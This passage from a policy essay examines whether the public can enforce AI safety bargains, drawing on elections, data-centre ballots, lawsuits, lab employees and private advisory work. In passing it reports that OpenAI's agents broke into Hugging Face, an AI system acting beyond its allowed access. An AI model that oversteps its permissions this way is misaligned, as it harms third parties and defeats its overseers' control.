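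The weakest condition at present may be *shared knowledge of the rules*. The summit between Trump and Xi was a public ritual of the sort that Chwe describes. But their agreement has no text, so observers cannot learn its terms, and the two governments cannot be sure that they have the same terms in mind. If China used an autonomous drone swarm in a crisis, Washington might call it a breach of a promise that Beijing never recorded.

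The US and Chinese militaries already have a better model in their written Rules of Behavior for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and they meet every year to review how each side has applied them. They met in Shanghai on 18–20 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). No court enforces those rules either, and dangerous encounters still occur, but each side can cite the rule it says the other has broken. A short written list of military decisions that must stay with a person would bring the Shenzhen understanding up to that standard.

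The evidence on *survival of changes in leadership* is mixed. Trump's understanding with Xi repeated and widened Biden's, and the initiatives of 1991 outlasted the Soviet Union. But the Biden administration's talks with China on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, had no second round. Formal terms and good inspections do not guarantee survival either. Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. That deal was not a treaty, but in 2019 he also withdrew from the binding 1987 treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, after accusing Russia of cheating. Binding treaties do usually require a state to give notice before it withdraws.

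The condition that *no party is about to dominate* depends on what governments believe, and American officials say openly that they are in a race they can win. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters after Shenzhen, "Whoever wins SI wins." Bessent said in the same week that the United States was ahead and must stay ahead. If Chinese leaders believe these claims, they have reason to want a limit now and to prepare sabotage in case they do not get one. The draft treaty would require an American president to give up the lead at the start, in return for inspections whose reliability nobody would know for years. The Russian tsar kept to the Concert of Europe partly because the settlement left him with the territory he wanted. An agreement that let the United States keep some of its advantage would likewise be easier for Washington to accept, but China would then have to trust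 a stronger rival not to use that advantage later.

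## Whether the public can be a party to the bargain

Trump and Xi could reach an understanding on military AI in one meeting because each could speak for a government. Nobody can speak for the public that way. The American public alone includes more than 250 million adults, who disagree with one another and see little of what happens inside an AI lab.

Members of the public also have little incentive to monitor AI labs. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a lab $50 million and exposes 250 million people to a risk that each would pay $2 to avoid. The test is worth $500 million to the public, ten times what it costs the lab. But nobody will spend a week reading evaluation reports to protect $2, especially when everyone else would share the benefit, while the lab has $50 million at stake and can afford lobbyists.

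A bargain among the few can be stable even if it leaves out the public, as the German nobles' rules left out the peasants, because it has to protect only those who help punish a breach. Whether the public is a party therefore depends on whether it can help punish one.

### What people want

Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty percent chose maintaining rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question did not specify how much slower, so the result probably overstates how much speed people would give up.

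In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Pew carried out the survey in August 2024 and published it in April 2025, so the answers predate both the break-ins of 2026 and the White House Accord. They suggest that most Americans would not trust labs to check each other's work, and that many would not trust the government to regulate the labs either.

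### Elections

By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. It is less clear how much this affected their votes. In NBC's poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Yet the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). These results can both be right, because a voter who is asked about data centres may call them important and still vote mainly on something else, such as the cost of living.

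Money from the industry did not reliably win close races. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, of which the side backed by crypto and AI funding groups had lost nine. Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal regulation, saw 41 of its 48 candidates win, but many of them held safe seats. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, won ten of 17 races. It lost its most prominent fight, a June primary in which it spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

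A vote is an imprecise way to punish a lab for a breach. Lab executives are not on the ballot, and voters judge a candidate on many subjects at once. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek webinar on 10 November that voters were angry at feeling less in control of a changing world, not at any one thing that had happened with AI. A lab could not tell from a vote driven by that anger which promise it should have kept.

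Elections may have more influence through politicians' fear of losing them. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium.

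Turning votes into federal law is harder. A bill needs to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and needs a president who will not veto it. As NDTV Profit notes, this makes it easier for a determined opponent to block a law than for supporters to pass one. The new Democratic majority in the House can act sooner through its committees, which don't need the president's consent to compel lab executives to testify. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Senator Ed Markey has already promised a great many subpoenas.

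### Local votes on data centres

The public's clearest success came in local ballots. The side that wanted limits on data centres won 40 of 41 contests on 3 November, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres. The exception was a North Dakota town that voted against an extra review of large developments.

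These votes mostly affect what companies build next. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and those with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* adds that existing data centres may command higher rents because they will face less new competition. Developers may also move to other states, as analysts suggest in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A ban could therefore benefit the companies that built earliest. It also gives labs no reason to keep their safety promises, because it affects them equally however careful they are.

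Bonatesta reports a different arrangement in Grove City, Ohio, where voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, or that needs more than 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A developer of such a project has to offer terms that residents will accept, which makes residents full parties to a bargain. But the bargain is about land, water and power, and residents are parties to it because a written rule requires their approval.

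### Courts and customers

People can sue the specific company that did the harm. A class action also solves much of the incentive problem, because a few people sue on behalf of thousands and their lawyers work for a share of the award. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That August, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT within weeks, though the lawsuit was not the only pressure on it.

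These plaintiffs could name a victim and an injury. But a lab that skips a safety test may raise everyone's risk slightly without injuring anyone until a disaster happens, and the damages might then exceed anything the company could pay. At the webinar Mills covered, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with a threat to human survival.

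Customers have less influence over safety than voters or plaintiffs do, and it is hard to name a safety promise that customers have enforced. They can punish a breach only if they hear of it and can switch to a safer product, but by autumn 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents. Many people use a model because their employer chose it. A breach may also harm someone else, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a satisfied customer has little reason to leave.

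### Lab employees

Employees know much more than the rest of the public, and a lab cannot easily replace its best researchers. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon accelerate its own development beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately.

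The letter had the support of some AI company leaders and was not a revolt. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment. The letter's request was addressed to the government, and it did not threaten employers.

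John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left the company, gave a better account of the letter's value when he said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The letter had the effect across rival labs that Chwe attributes to public ceremonies. But the signers agreed on less than the list of names suggests. The Decoder quotes an OpenAI researcher who hoped the new tools would not become excessive, and describes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic. The letter also didn't define anything that a lab could breach.

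Employees got a more definite result in a dispute over donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to Leading the Future and planned to give another $25 million. NDTV Profit reports that he backed out amid "massive pushback" from employees after the campaign against Bores. The employees were objecting to one identifiable act, and the person who could reverse it worked at their company.

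This influence is real, but employees are an odd stand-in for the public. Many own shares in the company they would be restraining, and OpenAI's dismissal of three people in October showed the risk of disputes with an employer. Their influence also comes from skills that the labs are trying to automate.

### If the powerful no longer need workers

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) starts from the view that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power largely to avoid riots and strikes. They also needed healthy, educated workers, which gave them a reason to support schools and hospitals. If AI and robots could do the work and much of the fighting, elites would lose both reasons to share. AI could also make revolt less likely by helping governments suppress dissent and by keeping people absorbed in virtual worlds.

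Suppose an economy produces 100 and a general strike would cost its owners 60. The owners would concede up to 60 to prevent one. If automation reduces the cost of a strike to 10, they will concede no more than 10, even if the workers need more.

Public finances could shift in the same direction. As people lost their jobs, income tax revenue would fall just as more of them needed welfare. Carvalho expects governments to make a deal with AI companies to replace the lost revenue. The companies would then gain influence over what the state paid for, much as Parliament gained power over the English Crown after 1688.

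The reply is that labour is only one source of the public's power. In the example, if voters could impose a tax of 40, the owners would have reason to concede up to 40 even if nobody worked for them. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Data centres have hardly anyone in them to go on strike (people in Buchanan's focus groups called them buildings where "nobody actually works"), yet voters in Ohio could still refuse to have them built. Divisions among the powerful also help the public, since rivals who need votes must offer voters something. Carvalho also cites research that attributes the spread of democracy partly to competition among elites. The 2026 contest between Public First and Leading the Future was competition of this kind, although both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry.

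The reply is convincing about the economy but less so about force. A tax of 40 is worth something to voters only if officials collect it and the police and army obey the government that voters chose. A president who wanted to ignore an election has so far needed thousands of these workers to cooperate, and automation could reduce that number. Carvalho presents the scenario as an unlikely catastrophe, not a forecast, and proposes to prevent it by strengthening institutions early, for example with competition law that limits economic control and with legislators chosen by lot. The argument and the reply both support the conclusion that the public should secure its legal powers while others still depend on its work.

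### What private bargaining gains and hides

Some people already try to protect the public by advising policymakers privately. Charbel-Raphael (2026), a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, describes this work in *The invisible side of AI governance*. About 70% of what CeSIA does is invisible to outsiders, mostly private memos and letters to a single policymaker. By this account, two or three people in the French executive matter more for AI policy than the whole parliament, and they listen to advisers who are discreet and useful. An adviser who arrives with a list of demands may not get a second meeting.

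The method gets results that a public campaign might not. When a UNESCO group drafted a report on limits for AI, the draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems behave. CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, which the group included. CeSIA also helped add questions about whistleblowers and risk thresholds to a questionnaire that AI companies receive under the G7 countries' reporting scheme.

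But the essay also lists questions the public cannot answer about who shaped decisions, such as who negotiated the Seoul commitments and who persuaded so many companies to sign the EU's code of practice. Charbel-Raphael admits not knowing many of the answers. If an insider at that level cannot say who shaped a rule, a voter cannot tell whether it was a safety group or a lab. Labs can also write private memos, and pay more people to do it.

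Private access is fragile too, because it can disappear when a new government takes office. It also rewards caution. Charbel-Raphael measures success partly by how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations, and reports a critic's objection that officials adopt mainly what they already found acceptable.

An earlier draft of the essay claimed that the public has no power. Charbel-Raphael withdrew this claim, noting that child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries because voters care about it. In a French poll by OpinionWay, supporters of "red lines" for AI outnumbered opponents nine to one. CeSIA can use this result to assure an adviser that a measure carries no political risk. The public limits what the parties to these negotiations can agree on, but it does not take part and may never learn what they agreed.

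### What institutions add

Tested against the seven conditions, the public does badly on its own, and formal institutions help with every one of them.

| Condition | The public on its own | What a formal institution can add |
|---|---|---|
| **Continued dealings** | It cannot leave, but its attention moves on | Elections and reports on fixed dates |
| **Few parties** | Millions of people, none of whom can commit the rest | A regulator, legislature or class action that acts for them |
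| **Quick detection** | It depends on leaks, journalists and what labs disclose | Inspectors and a duty to report incidents |
| **Means of retaliation** | Protests and boycotts, which often miss the offender | Fines, damages and the power to withhold permits |
| **Shared knowledge of the rules** | Many people never read the promises, and readers interpret them differently | A public ruling on what counts as a breach |
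| **No party about to dominate** | It cannot judge a lab's lead, and automation may weaken its hold | Competition law, and votes that do not depend on having a job |
| **Survival of changes in leadership** | It has no leader to lose, but campaigns fade | Laws that stay in force until someone repeals them |

Watchdogs, journalists and evaluators can fill some of these gaps informally by keeping records of labs' conduct, like the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model. But unlike the merchants in that model, who can refuse to trade with cheats, the public seldom has anything effective to withhold. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, the accusation could have consequences only because of a California law.

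A formal institution does not automatically include the people it affects, either. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six arrangements for governing AI, partly by whether those people can challenge and overturn decisions. American courts have more formal authority than almost any other body, yet when they use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, the defendant cannot inspect the algorithm or contest its inputs. The Food and Drug Administration does better with medical devices that use AI. It publishes summaries of its decisions, holds advisory meetings in public, keeps a database of reported harms and can recall a product. Across the six cases, the public's ability to contest decisions was among the weakest features. The ratings are one analyst's judgments, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis, but the contrast between the courts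 and the drug regulator is clear.

For the public to be a party, someone must have the power and the duty to act for it, and must not answer to the labs or to the officials bargaining with them. The public also has to defend that arrangement, as it has to defend elections in Fearon's account. But far fewer people would notice if a government quietly cut the budget of the office that tests AI models than if it cancelled an election.
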